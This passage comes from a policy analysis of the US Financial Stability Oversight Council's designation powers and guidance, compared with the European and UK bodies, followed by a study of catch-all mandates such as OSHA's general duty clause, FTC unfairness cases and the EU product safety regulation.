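One agency had tried to take on some of this work before the crash. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for public comments on whether privately traded derivatives such as swaps needed more regulation. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from the commission's oversight. The commission's attempt to take on an obscure task fits Niskanen's theory. The response to the crash fits Buzbee's account of the regulatory commons better, since American, European and British politicians all created new watchdogs within two and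 a half years of AIG's rescue.

### The US Council's members and powers

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 abolished OTS and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury secretary chairs it. The other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert whom the president appoints. Five more members, including three state regulators, have no vote. Although an insurer's troubles were part of the reason for creating the council, no independent insurance expert is on the attendance lists for its meetings of December 2025 and May, July and September 2026.

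The Council has three main ways to act:

- **Designating a company.** Members can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress or its activities could threaten US financial stability. This takes two-thirds of the voting members then in office, including the chair. With all ten seats filled, seven members must agree, and the Treasury secretary can block a designation alone.
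- **Designating market infrastructure.** Members can also designate payment systems and clearing houses, which allows regulators to impose stricter risk management on them.
- **Recommending rules.** Under section 120 of the Act, the Council can publicly recommend that an agency regulate an activity more strictly. The agency must do so or explain in writing why not.

The Office of Financial Research, a separate office in the Treasury, collects data for the Council and can compel financial companies to supply it, a power the AI security institutes do not have.

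The Council has a wide legal remit. According to the Federal Register (2026), its purposes include identifying risks that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace". But most of its members run agencies of their own, so when one of those agencies is too lenient, the person responsible is also a member of the Council.

### Four designations and a court defeat

In 2013 the Council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential, and in December 2014 it added MetLife. GE Capital was the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric, and the other three were insurers.

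Designation seems to have changed GE Capital the most. In 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business, partly to escape designation. By June 2016 the subsidiary had shed more than half its assets and relied much less on short-term borrowing, so the Council removed the designation. Supporters of designation can argue that the system worked as intended, because a company that was too dangerous became smaller and safer. But designation was not the only cause, since General Electric's shareholders also wanted the company to return to manufacturing.

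MetLife sued instead, and in March 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation on three grounds, which FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) summarise. The Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious trouble, had not adequately specified or quantified how that trouble would threaten the financial system, and had not considered what designation would cost the company.

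The Council's lawyers had argued that the law asks whether a company's distress "could" pose a threat, so members may assume the distress and study its effects. The judge answered that the Council had promised in its own guidance to consider a company's vulnerability and then had not done so. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided who was right.

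The Council released AIG in September 2017, on a divided vote, and Prudential in October 2018, although Prudential had not shrunk as GE Capital had. The law professor Jeremy Kress argued in *The Last SIFI* (2018) that releasing Prudential was unwise and unlawful. No non-bank company has been under this form of supervision since then.

Even before the releases, designation was only a first step, because the Federal Reserve then had to write the special rules for designated companies. It finished a set for GE Capital in 2015 but never completed its planned capital rules for the large insurers.

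All eight payment and clearing companies that the Council designated in 2012 are still designated. Staff reviewed them again in 2026, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026). These companies may have resisted designation less than insurers did because they already had federal regulators. Designation strengthened that existing arrangement, whereas it gave insurers a second supervisor on top of their state regulators.

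### Four versions of the rules

The law does not define a threat to financial stability, so each administration has been able to set its own threshold for designation.

| Guidance | Looks at activities before companies | Requires a cost-benefit analysis | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No | No | "Significant" damage to the economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | "Severe" damage to the economy |
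| 2023 | No | No | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | "Severe" damage to the economy |

Under an activities-based approach, members worried about a practice such as insurers lending out their bonds would first ask the insurance regulators to limit it across the industry. They would consider designating a particular insurer only if that failed. This approach treats competitors equally and uses the expertise of existing regulators, but it depends on those regulators agreeing there is a problem.

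A cost-benefit analysis sounds neutral, but the two sides are not equally easy to measure. Suppose designating a company would cost it and its customers $200 million a year and might help prevent a crisis that would cost $1 trillion. The designation is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of the crisis by more than

$200 million / $1 trillion = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. No historical data could show whether the true reduction is one in 1,000 or one in 50,000. The company's costs, by contrast, appear in its accounts. The 2026 proposal allows members to consider benefits they cannot quantify, which helps, but someone who opposed a designation would still have the more precise number.

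The U.S. Treasury announced that the Council voted unanimously in March 2026 to propose the latest version of its guidance. The proposal would add two steps. Members could write to an agency about a risk and ask for a written plan and timetable in reply. After a preliminary evaluation of a company, they would also identify what the company or its regulators could do to address the threat. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, praised the proposal as more tailored in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). Critics warned that it would erode the Council's authority over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026). Members were still working on the final text in July.

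The dispute over guidance may matter less than either side thinks. The 2023 version made designation easier, but the Council still designated no firms. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the Council has made no new designations in more than a decade, under presidents of both parties.

The inspectors general who oversee the member agencies reported in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. Officials explained that they had not selected any company to consider. Other committees were still monitoring risks, and the member agencies told the auditors that the Council could do its job without these meetings. The auditors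 accepted this and suggested changing the charter. But the agencies were judging an arrangement they run themselves, and the auditors declined to say whether the designation process was adequate, because the Council was about to change it.

### A new meaning for financial stability

In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the Council would examine whether regulation was weakening economic growth (ABA Banking Journal, *Financial stability council to focus on regulatory burden, economic security*, 2025). Earlier members had mainly looked for weaknesses in the financial system, but under Bessent the Council can also count a burdensome rule as a risk to stability.

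Part of his criticism was fair. Bessent (2026) complained to the Senate that past annual reports had described nearly every major market as a vulnerability, and such a list gives regulators little idea where to begin. His broader definition has some logic too, since banks in a growing economy earn more and can absorb larger losses. But it also lets a chair loosen rules through a body that Congress created to find neglected risks.

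The Council's work on AI has followed the same path. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that members first named AI as a risk to the financial system in December 2023, mainly because of cyberattacks and faulty models at financial firms. In December 2025 they heard plans for an AI working group that would help regulators use AI, find rules that discourage financial firms from using it, and assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. In the public part of that meeting, Bessent criticised a "short-sighted focus on safety at all costs". The closed part covered the working groups and the rewriting of the designation guidance in about 18 minutes, although the members' deputies had discussed the guidance beforehand.

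The third objective is broad enough to touch on structural risks. The group was to consider a mismatch between AI investment and adoption, effects on jobs, and dependence on particular sources of credit, energy and supplies. If hundreds of banks came to rely on the same two AI companies, members would have a reason to study that concentration, but they would focus on what would happen to the banks if one of the companies failed. It would be outside the Council's job to consider whether the two companies had gained too much political power.

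In 2026 the Treasury held four roundtables on AI with companies and regulators. At the last one, in May, participants discussed global competition and bottlenecks in energy and hardware. They also asked for less prescriptive regulation, and the results were to inform recommendations on "barriers to innovation", according to the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the Council's staff, later argued in a Treasury press release that reluctance to innovate can itself become a risk to financial stability. The working group therefore has to both promote AI and watch for its dangers. Biber's research on agencies with conflicting goals suggests that the goal with more visible results will take priority.

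Officials moved faster when the danger was specific. In April 2026, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of large banks to discuss the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Treasury and the Federal Reserve could have called such a meeting without the Council, though both men's seats on it may have made this easier. Council members discussed AI risks in May and received a report from the working group in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The main topics in September were markets, household finances and bank deregulation. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that members also approved a $9.3 million budget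 for the coming year. The budget covers the Council's own office and the insurance expert's, but not the research office.

### The money market fund dispute

A council that identifies a risk may still need a member agency to deal with it. The longest public test of this began with money market funds, which take cash from savers and companies and lend it for short periods. Investors treat these funds much like bank accounts because the funds traditionally kept their share price at $1.

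That fixed price can cause a run. Suppose a fund has 100 million shares and assets worth $99.6 million. Each share is worth 99.6 cents, which rounds up to $1, so investors can still withdraw at the full price. If holders of half the shares do, the fund pays out $50 million and has $49.6 million left for the other 50 million shares. Those are now worth 99.2 cents each, too little to round up to $1. The investors who waited bear the whole loss, so each investor has a reason to withdraw before the others.

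In September 2008 a large money market fund that had lent to the bank Lehman Brothers could no longer pay investors a full dollar per share. Investors withdrew roughly $300 billion from similar funds within days, until the Treasury guaranteed their money. The SEC, which regulates the funds, tightened its rules in 2010. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, wanted to go further but gave up in August 2012 because three of the five commissioners would not support her plan.

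In November 2012 the Council then proposed to use section 120 and offered three options. Funds could let their share price move with the value of their assets, hold a 1% cushion against losses and delay part of each large withdrawal, or hold a 3% cushion along with other safeguards. The SEC would have had to adopt the Council's final recommendation or publicly explain its refusal.

The SEC wrote its own rules instead, and the Council never finalised its recommendation. In July 2014 the commissioners voted three to two to require a floating share price for funds that served institutions and held company or municipal debt. They also let funds charge withdrawal fees or temporarily block withdrawals (a "gate") if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total.

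In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors ran again. The affected institutional funds lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks, and the Federal Reserve had to support the market as it had in 2008. The gates seem to have made things worse. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues found larger withdrawals from funds closer to the 30% threshold, where investors had most reason to fear being locked in. Commissioner Kara Stein had warned of this when she voted against the rule. The SEC abolished the gates in 2023.

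The turf explanation fits much of this story. Money market funds are close to the SEC's core work, and its commissioners acted once another body threatened to tell them what to do. Other explanations fit too. The three reluctant commissioners may have wanted better evidence, since they had asked the SEC's economists for a study, which appeared at the end of November 2012. The fund industry had also lobbied hard against Schapiro's plan. Schapiro sat on the Council and supported its proposal, so the sharpest disagreement was within the SEC, not between the SEC and the Council.

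It is also unclear whether the Council's approach would have prevented the second run. One of its three options was a moving price, which the affected funds already had in 2020. The loss cushions might have worked better, but nobody tried them. The Council probably sped up the reform, but it had no power to impose a stricter one.

### Europe's Board and Britain's Committee

The European Systemic Risk Board began work in January 2011. It can issue warnings and make non-binding recommendations to EU institutions, governments and regulators, which must act on a recommendation or explain why they have not. Britain's Financial Policy Committee is part of the Bank of England and gained its legal powers in April 2013. It can give regulators binding directions, but only on how to use tools that Parliament has approved.

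| | US Council | European Board | UK Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Treasury secretary, eight federal regulators and an insurance expert vote | Central bank governors, EU supervisors, the European Commission and scientific advisers | Six Bank officials, five outside experts and the head of the Financial Conduct Authority vote |
| Information | Agencies share data, and the research office can compel companies to supply more | Requests data from supervisors and central banks | Uses data that the Bank and other regulators collect |
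| Binding powers | Can designate non-bank companies and market infrastructure | None | Sets an extra capital requirement for banks and can direct regulators on tools such as mortgage limits |
| Accountability | Reports and testifies to Congress; courts can overturn designations | Reports to the European Parliament, where its chair attends hearings | Publishes records of its meetings and answers to a House of Commons committee |

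The differences in membership matter as much as the differences in power. Six of the UK Committee's twelve voters work for the Bank of England, whose staff also supervise Britain's banks. When the Committee makes recommendations to the bank supervisors, its members are largely advising their own colleagues, and they need few votes from rival agencies to reach agreement. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote, so no minister has the veto that the US Treasury secretary holds. The government does send the Committee an annual letter setting out its economic policy, which the Committee has a secondary duty to support.

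In June 2014 the Committee recommended that high-risk mortgages, those of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income, make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. The regulators introduced the limit within months, although the Committee did not yet have the power to give them a binding direction on mortgages.

The European Board's recommendations have produced slower results. In 2011 it asked every EU country to put an authority in charge of systemic risk by July 2013. Most countries complied, many by adapting an existing institution. But under "act or explain", a government can delay for years as long as it keeps giving reasons. Italy did not adopt the necessary decree until December 2023.

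### Noticing a risk and reducing it

All three bodies have found risks that were hard to see before. One example in the United States is the repo market, where banks and investment funds borrow cash for short periods with bonds as collateral. In recent years the research office began to collect data on a poorly documented part of this market. The Council heard in May 2026 that repo trading across US borders made up about $4.1 trillion of a $13 trillion market, three times larger than earlier measurements had shown. Trouble at a foreign bank could therefore spread to American lenders more easily than regulators had realised.

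The main reform of that market came from a member agency, the SEC. Its rule will require most trades in US government debt to pass through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and absorbs the loss if one cannot pay. The research office estimated that the rule would have raised the share of government-bond repo cleared this way from 45% to 77% in 2025. The Council has supported and monitored the change, but the SEC had the power to make it, and used that power again in February 2025 to postpone the deadlines.

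In 2018, Britain's Financial Policy Committee examined a risk in pension funds and called for closer monitoring, four years before the risk caused a crisis. Many funds had used borrowed money and derivatives to protect themselves against falling interest rates. If rates rose sharply, they would need cash quickly and might have to sell government bonds. In September 2022 rates jumped after the government announced large tax cuts, the funds sold bonds, and the sales pushed prices down further. The Bank of England had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

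The Committee's binding powers did not help because they mostly concern banks and mortgages. The Pensions Regulator had no seat on the Committee, and many of the investment vehicles were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg. The Committee did not recommend a specific minimum level of resilience until March 2023, after the crisis. It still publishes its view of the risks in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), so outsiders can at least check what it noticed and when.

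In Europe, the Board warned eight countries in November 2016 about risky housing markets. By September 2019 it had judged that six of them had not done enough and sent them recommendations. One was Luxembourg, which passed a law that December allowing limits on mortgages and applied them from January 2021. The recommendation may have helped, but Luxembourg's parliament was already considering the law. The Board grades countries' compliance, and many receive good marks. These grades help identify countries that lag, but they cannot show what a country would have done without the Board.

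Edge and Liang tried to measure the effect of such bodies across countries in *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020). The buffer is extra capital that banks build up when lending is growing quickly and can use in a downturn. Countries with a financial stability committee were more likely to use the buffer, especially if the committee had stronger powers and fewer member agencies. This supports the idea that clear responsibility matters more than broad membership. But countries that take the risk seriously may also be more likely to create strong committees, so the committees may not have caused the difference. Edge and Liang suspect that some governments created theirs mainly for show.

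The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar view of the American Council in 2016. It found that the Council's powers did not fully match its mission, because members could recommend action against many risks but could not require it, and it suggested that Congress consider changing the law. Congress has not broadened those powers since. The FSOC Improvement Act, which the fund industry wants the Senate to pass, would require members to consider alternatives before they designate a company.

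## Do catch-all mandates reach harms that no rule names?

Catch-all mandates do reach harms that no rule names, but mostly when one company is causing serious harm and has a practical way to stop. A catch-all mandate is a broadly worded duty or power meant to cover such harms. American workplace law, American consumer law and European product law each contain one. Officials have used them against dangerous whale shows, careless data security and sofas that burned people's skin. Officials have had less success with harms that build up slowly or have several causes, such as heat illness and injuries from repetitive work.

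### The general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Labor Department's safety agency, OSHA, write standards for particular dangers. The Act's general duty clause covers dangers without a standard. It requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Thomas E. Perez* (2014) lists the four things OSHA must prove:

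1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible way existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

The case began in February 2010, when a killer whale called Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show in Orlando, and she drowned. OSHA had no standard on working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the clause. Brancheau's death settled the first and third elements, and SeaWorld contested the other two.

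The court took SeaWorld's own precautions and incident reports as proof that it knew about the danger, despite its argument that its training programme had brought the risk under control. Tilikum had already killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and SeaWorld had banned its staff from swimming with him. The company's reports described whales that attacked without warning signs or ignored emergency signals. Using such evidence could discourage companies from keeping careful records, although OSHA can also rely on what the rest of the industry recognised.

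SeaWorld also made the fourth element easy to prove. After Brancheau's death it kept trainers behind barriers or at a distance from Tilikum, so it could evidently take similar precautions with its other whales. Two of the three judges upheld the citation. The fine was $7,000, a tenth of what OSHA had proposed.

The decision also shows that the clause covers only hazards the employer can prevent. That limit had already ruled out a citation against a property manager for violence by residents of its apartment buildings. In 1984 the same court had held that the clause applies to physical conditions and not to company policies. The policy in that case barred women of childbearing age from jobs with high lead exposure unless they had been sterilised.

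### Heat and repetitive strain

The general duty clause has dealt less well with heat at work, a much more common danger than killer whales. In its 2024 proposal for a heat standard, OSHA counted at least 348 heat citations under the clause between 1986 and 2023, about nine a year. Official statistics recorded an average of 34 deaths a year from environmental heat at work between 1992 and 2022, which OSHA considers an undercount.

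When inspectors find a hazard but cannot prove all four elements, they can send a hazard alert letter, which suggests improvements but does not bind the employer. They have issued far more of these letters than citations.

| Campaign | Inspections | Citations under the clause | Alert letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, April 2022 to June 2024 | 5,038 | 56 | 736 |
| Ergonomics in warehousing and delivery, fiscal 2018 to 2023 | 2,490 (for all hazards) | 11 | 28 |

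Only about 1% of the heat inspections led to a citation under the clause. Some employers were presumably protecting their workers well, but the letters suggest that inspectors saw many problems they could not prove to the required standard.

Two lost cases show why proof is difficult. In the first, a temporary worker for A.H. Sturgill Roofing collapsed on his first day and later died of complications from heat stroke. He had been pushing old roofing material off a roof in temperatures of 72 to 82°F (22 to 28°C) (Haynes Boone, *increased bar for establishing existence of a heat hazard*). In 2019 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that hears employers' appeals, overturned the citation by two votes to one (The National Law Review, *The Heat is Off… Review Commission Reverses Decision in Heat Stress Case*, 2019). The majority found too little evidence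 that the conditions were hazardous.

The other case concerned postal workers who fell ill on their rounds in the summer of 2016. The Postal Service's economist argued that the chance of heat illness on an average working day was close to zero. OSHRC replied that his average included carriers in Alaska and drivers in air-conditioned vans. He had also said that a risk below one in twenty was not statistically significant. With about 300,000 carriers, 15,000 would have to fall ill every working day to reach that threshold.

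OSHRC therefore accepted that the heat was hazardous, but in 2023 it threw out all four citations. OSHA had proposed rest breaks, training, monitoring and less time outdoors. Its lawyers did not argue on appeal how far these measures would reduce the danger, so they failed to prove the fourth element.

Before OSHA proposed a heat rule in 2024, Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, described the agency as "largely unsuccessful" in defending heat citations under the general duty clause. Employers' lawyers have an interest in discouraging citations, and OSHA had an interest in showing that it needed a new rule. But the two sides want opposite things, so their agreement that the clause works poorly for heat is fairly convincing.

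Ergonomic injuries, such as back strain from repeated lifting, are even harder to address under the general duty clause. *Worker Safety and Health*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates that muscle and joint disorders made up 49% of serious injuries in general warehousing. OSHA cited 2,506 violations in warehousing and delivery over six years, but only 11 were ergonomic violations of the clause, and employers contested all 11. One OSHA manager told GAO that it can be difficult to find a feasible remedy for injuries caused by the pace of work.

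OSHA's largest ergonomics effort targeted Amazon and began with inspections in 2022. Ten cases were due for trial in 2025, but OSHA and Amazon settled in December 2024. OSHA withdrew nine of the ten citations, and Amazon emphasises that the settlement contained no claim of wrongdoing on those nine and no order to adopt new controls. Retail TouchPoints reports that the company still paid $145,000, more than 90% of the proposed penalties, and agreed to apply ergonomic measures across its US warehouses. The Labor Department told Supply Chain Dive that Amazon would also allow monitoring inspections.

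OSHA therefore got a wider commitment than it would have from a ruling on one warehouse. But the settlement set no precedent for other employers, and it lasts only two years, according to the Department of Labor (2024).

### The FTC's power over unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". This power is separate from the FTC's competition work on AI companies. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers, but it can be unfair even if the company told no lies. Since 1994 the Act has set three conditions for unfairness:

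- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Suppose a hotel chain could spend $50,000 a year on better computer security and so reduce the yearly chance of a data breach from 4% to 1%. If a breach would cost its customers $5 million, the expected saving is

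(0.04 − 0.01) × $5 million = $150,000

Guests cannot inspect the hotel's servers before they book, and the $50,000 saved does not outweigh the injury, so the FTC could call the weak security unfair even if no rule mentions hotels or passwords.

The test was looser in the 1960s and 1970s, when commissioners also considered whether a practice offended public policy or was immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous. In 1978 the FTC proposed restrictions on television advertising to young children, including a ban on advertisements aimed at those too young to understand them. Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies fought the plan, and a *Washington Post* editorial compared the agency to a "national nanny". In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse briefly and barred it from basing its children's advertising rule on unfairness.

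That December the commissioners sent the Senate a narrower test based on consumer injury. Congress put it into law in 1994 with small changes. Public policy can now support a finding of unfairness but cannot be its main basis. The commissioners also wrote that they were not concerned with trivial or speculative harms, though a small harm to each of many people could count as substantial. The test is much easier to apply to lost money than to lost political influence.

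#### Data security

The FTC's narrower power over unfair practices still covered a harm that Congress had not foreseen. From 2005 the agency brought unfairness cases against companies that failed to protect customers' data. One was the hotel company Wyndham, whose systems hackers had broken into three times in 2008 and 2009, stealing payment details from more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that if the FTC could regulate computer security, it could also sue supermarkets that failed to sweep up banana peels. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, reasoning that even a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if its negligence had harmed that many customers.

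Wyndham also complained that the FTC had never told it what security to provide. The court held that the company needed only fair notice that its conduct could break the statute, and that it should have recognized this possibility after the second attack. SeaWorld's complaint about notice had failed for a similar reason, since its whales had repeatedly attacked trainers before Brancheau died. Courts are therefore more willing to apply a vague duty once similar harm has happened, which is a serious weakness if the first disaster could be very large.

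LabMD, a medical testing company, successfully challenged an FTC order in 2018. A program on an employee's computer had made information on about 9,300 patients available on a file-sharing network, and the FTC had ordered the company to set up a "reasonable" security programme. An appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct was unfair, but threw out the order because it did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. A court could not fairly punish a company for breaching such a vague instruction.

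Wyndham argued unsuccessfully that the law was too vague, but LabMD won by arguing that the FTC's order was. The FTC then wrote more detailed orders, which were easier to enforce but required officials to know which specific measures would fix the problem. In the postal cases, OSHA lacked proof that particular measures would work.

#### AI

The FTC's clearest unfairness case on AI was against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system falsely matched many customers, and staff then followed, searched or accused them. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The case fit the unfairness test well because one company had harmed identifiable people who could not have avoided the harm.

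The Rytr case shows how quickly such a mandate can shrink without any change to the statute. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of unfairly giving customers the means to produce detailed fake reviews. Two of the five commissioners objected, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chair in January 2025. That July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission cancelled Rytr's order, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

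The critics' objection was reasonable, since a tool that can write fake reviews can also write honest ones, and the FTC had not shown that Rytr's customers had published fakes. But the reversal also shows that the use of a broad power depends on the views of whoever holds it. The same leadership did choose to act on an AI danger to identifiable and sympathetic people when, in September 2025, it demanded information from seven companies about how their companion chatbots affect children.

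### The EU's safety net for products

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024, when it replaced a directive from 2001. It bars companies from selling unsafe consumer products. If another EU law regulates a product, the Regulation covers only the risks that the other law leaves out. The preamble to the AI Act calls the Regulation a "safety net" for AI products that are not high-risk.

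A product is safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and compatible with its use, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Suppose software in a connected exercise bike pushes people with weak hearts too hard, and no other EU law covers this danger. The maker has to assess the risk before selling the bike, taking into account any functions that learn or change. If the bike is dangerous, national authorities can order a recall.

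In one way this is broader than the American general duty clause, because officials do not have to show that the maker or its industry already recognised the hazard. A dangerous product can be recalled even if it complies with a technical standard. The preamble also includes mental health, which could matter for AI toys and companions.

But the Regulation applies only to products that consumers use, or are likely to use, and only when those products pose a risk to consumers' health or safety. Lawyers have debated whether software sold on its own counts as a product. A company that supplies AI systems only to an army sells nothing to consumers, and one that buys most of a country's computing power may not have made any product unsafe. The Regulation also does not cover harm to society as a whole, which the AI Act includes in its definition of systemic risk.

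National authorities sent more than 4,000 alerts about dangerous products through the EU's warning system in 2024, and cosmetics and toys were the most common categories. The system is active, but we can learn little from these alerts about the catch-all mandate, because cosmetics and toys each have specific rules of their own.

### How courts narrow broad mandates

American judges have become more suspicious of agencies that claim large new powers under old, broadly worded laws. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. In January 2022 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning when it blocked an OSHA rule that would have required large employers to have their workers, about 84 million people, vaccinated against COVID-19 or regularly tested. OSHA had issued the rule under its power to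 write emergency standards, not under the general duty clause, but the same reasoning could apply to any broadly worded power. The Court named the doctrine that June, when it limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power over emissions from power stations.

The doctrine is a particular problem for catch-all mandates. Legislators choose general words because they cannot predict every harm, but those words may not be enough under the doctrine if a new harm turns out to be very important. Officials who bring a small case are less likely to face this obstacle.

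In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, a 40-year-old practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. It held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The SeaWorld judges had said they would defer to the Labor secretary's reasonable interpretations of the safety act. A court hearing the case today would owe the secretary no such deference.

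The change may matter less than it seems, because Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion and courts must still respect factual findings supported by enough evidence. The D.C. Circuit treated whether close contact with whales was a recognised hazard as a question of fact, so SeaWorld might well lose again. An agency that wanted to extend "hazard" to something that was not physically dangerous would have a much weaker case.

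Officials may also narrow a mandate before a court tells them to. In *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), OSHA proposed to stop using the clause against risks that are inseparable from a professional activity, such as stunts or sports. It adopted the reasoning of Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who had dissented in the SeaWorld case. Kavanaugh thought that Congress could not have silently given the Labor Department power to remake sports and entertainment. OSHA also cited the later major questions cases in support.

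OSHA estimated that the change would affect only about 1,500 employees. Ogletree Deakins' *OSHA’s Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* argues that critics misunderstood how limited the change is, and the estimate supports that view. But the reasoning behind the change could apply to other employers. If the general duty clause cannot cover dangers that are central to a whale show, a future employer could argue that it cannot cover dangers that are central to its own business.

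### Politics, staff and the choice of cases

OSHA later had an experience similar to the FTC's in 1980. It issued an ergonomics standard in November 2000, and Congress cancelled the standard the following March. The law Congress used bars OSHA from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation.

OSHA's heat rule may also fail. In July 2026 a House committee voted along party lines to approve a bill that would block it (Wittenberg 2026, *Panel advances bill to kill worker heat protections*). The bill's sponsor, Mark Messmer, calls the rule unnecessary because states can protect workers themselves. Garza (2026), in *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*, points out that Texas and Florida have stopped their local governments from protecting workers from heat.

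Staffing limits broad mandates even when nobody challenges them. In fiscal 2023, OSHA had an average of 878 compliance officers for about 8 million workplaces and inspected around 34,000 of them. At that rate, inspecting every workplace once would take more than 230 years.

Cases under the clause also take more work than ordinary ones. A photograph of a missing guardrail could show that an employer had broken a specific rule, but to prove an ergonomic hazard under the clause, inspectors may have to film people at work, measure their movements, analyse injury records and consult specialists, all within six months of the violation. One manager told GAO that even two ergonomic citations would mean a busy year for a local office.

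OSHA officials therefore consider how strong each case is before they pursue it. This is sensible, because a defeat wastes time and may create a bad precedent. But it also means that, in practice, a catch-all reaches the harms that are easiest to prove, which are not necessarily the worst. Biber similarly found that agencies favour goals they can measure. Heat is a worrying example, because OSHA lost prominent heat cases even though it had presumably picked ones it expected to win.

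Weak penalties add to the problem. SeaWorld's $7,000 fine meant little to a large company, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from going straight to court under one section of its Act to recover consumers' money. Enforcement can still change a company's behaviour through orders, bad publicity and the threat of a later penalty.

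### Can a catch-all be a bridge to a specific rule?

Defenders of catch-all mandates can accept most of these limits and still argue that the mandates are useful for a while. On this view, officials use the broad power when a new harm appears, early cases show how it happens and what prevents it, and legislators or regulators then write a specific rule. Congress seems to have intended something like this in 1970, when a House committee wrote that the general duty clause would protect workers where "no standard has yet been enacted".

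The record is mixed:

| Harm | Action under the catch-all | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Skin burns from a mould-killing chemical in sofas | EU-wide temporary ban, 2009 | Permanent EU ban, 2012 |
| Infections from blood at work | OSHA citations in the late 1980s | OSHA standard, 1991 |
| Poor data security | FTC unfairness cases from 2005 | No general federal law by the end of 2025 |
| Heat at work | OSHA citations since at least 1986 | Proposed in 2024, not final by August 2026 |
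| Ergonomic injuries | OSHA citations before and after 2000 | Issued in 2000, cancelled in 2001 |

The sofa case is the best example. Manufacturers had packed furniture with sachets of dimethyl fumarate to prevent mould, and people in several countries developed painful skin reactions. The European Commission used the old product safety directive to ban consumer products containing the chemical. Each ban lasted only a year, so officials had to keep renewing it until the EU added a permanent one to its chemicals law. Officials knew which substance was responsible, there were other ways to prevent mould, and an existing law could hold a permanent ban.

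OSHA's bloodborne pathogens standard is weaker evidence that citations under a catch-all clause lead to a specific rule. Before issuing the standard, the agency used its general duty clause to cite employers who left health workers exposed to hepatitis B and HIV. But unions had also petitioned for a standard, the AIDS epidemic had frightened the public, and Congress set a deadline for the final rule. The standard might have been issued at about the same time without the citations.

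The FTC's catch-all mandate only partly reached data security harms. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that the agency's settlements had become a kind of common law, which company lawyers studied for guidance. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and the LabMD case showed that a company could get a vague order thrown out by challenging it in court.

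Heat is the hardest case for those who defend the general duty clause as a stopgap until a specific rule exists. The government's workplace health institute recommended a heat standard in 1972, and 12 of 15 members of an OSHA advisory committee agreed soon afterwards that heat stress warranted one. OSHA did not propose one until 2024. According to comments by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, OSHA rejected a petition for a heat rule in 2012, saying it lacked justification, and relied on guidance about water, rest and shade. The general duty clause may even have made waiting easier, since officials could say that workers already had some protection. But nobody can show that a rule would have come sooner without the clause.

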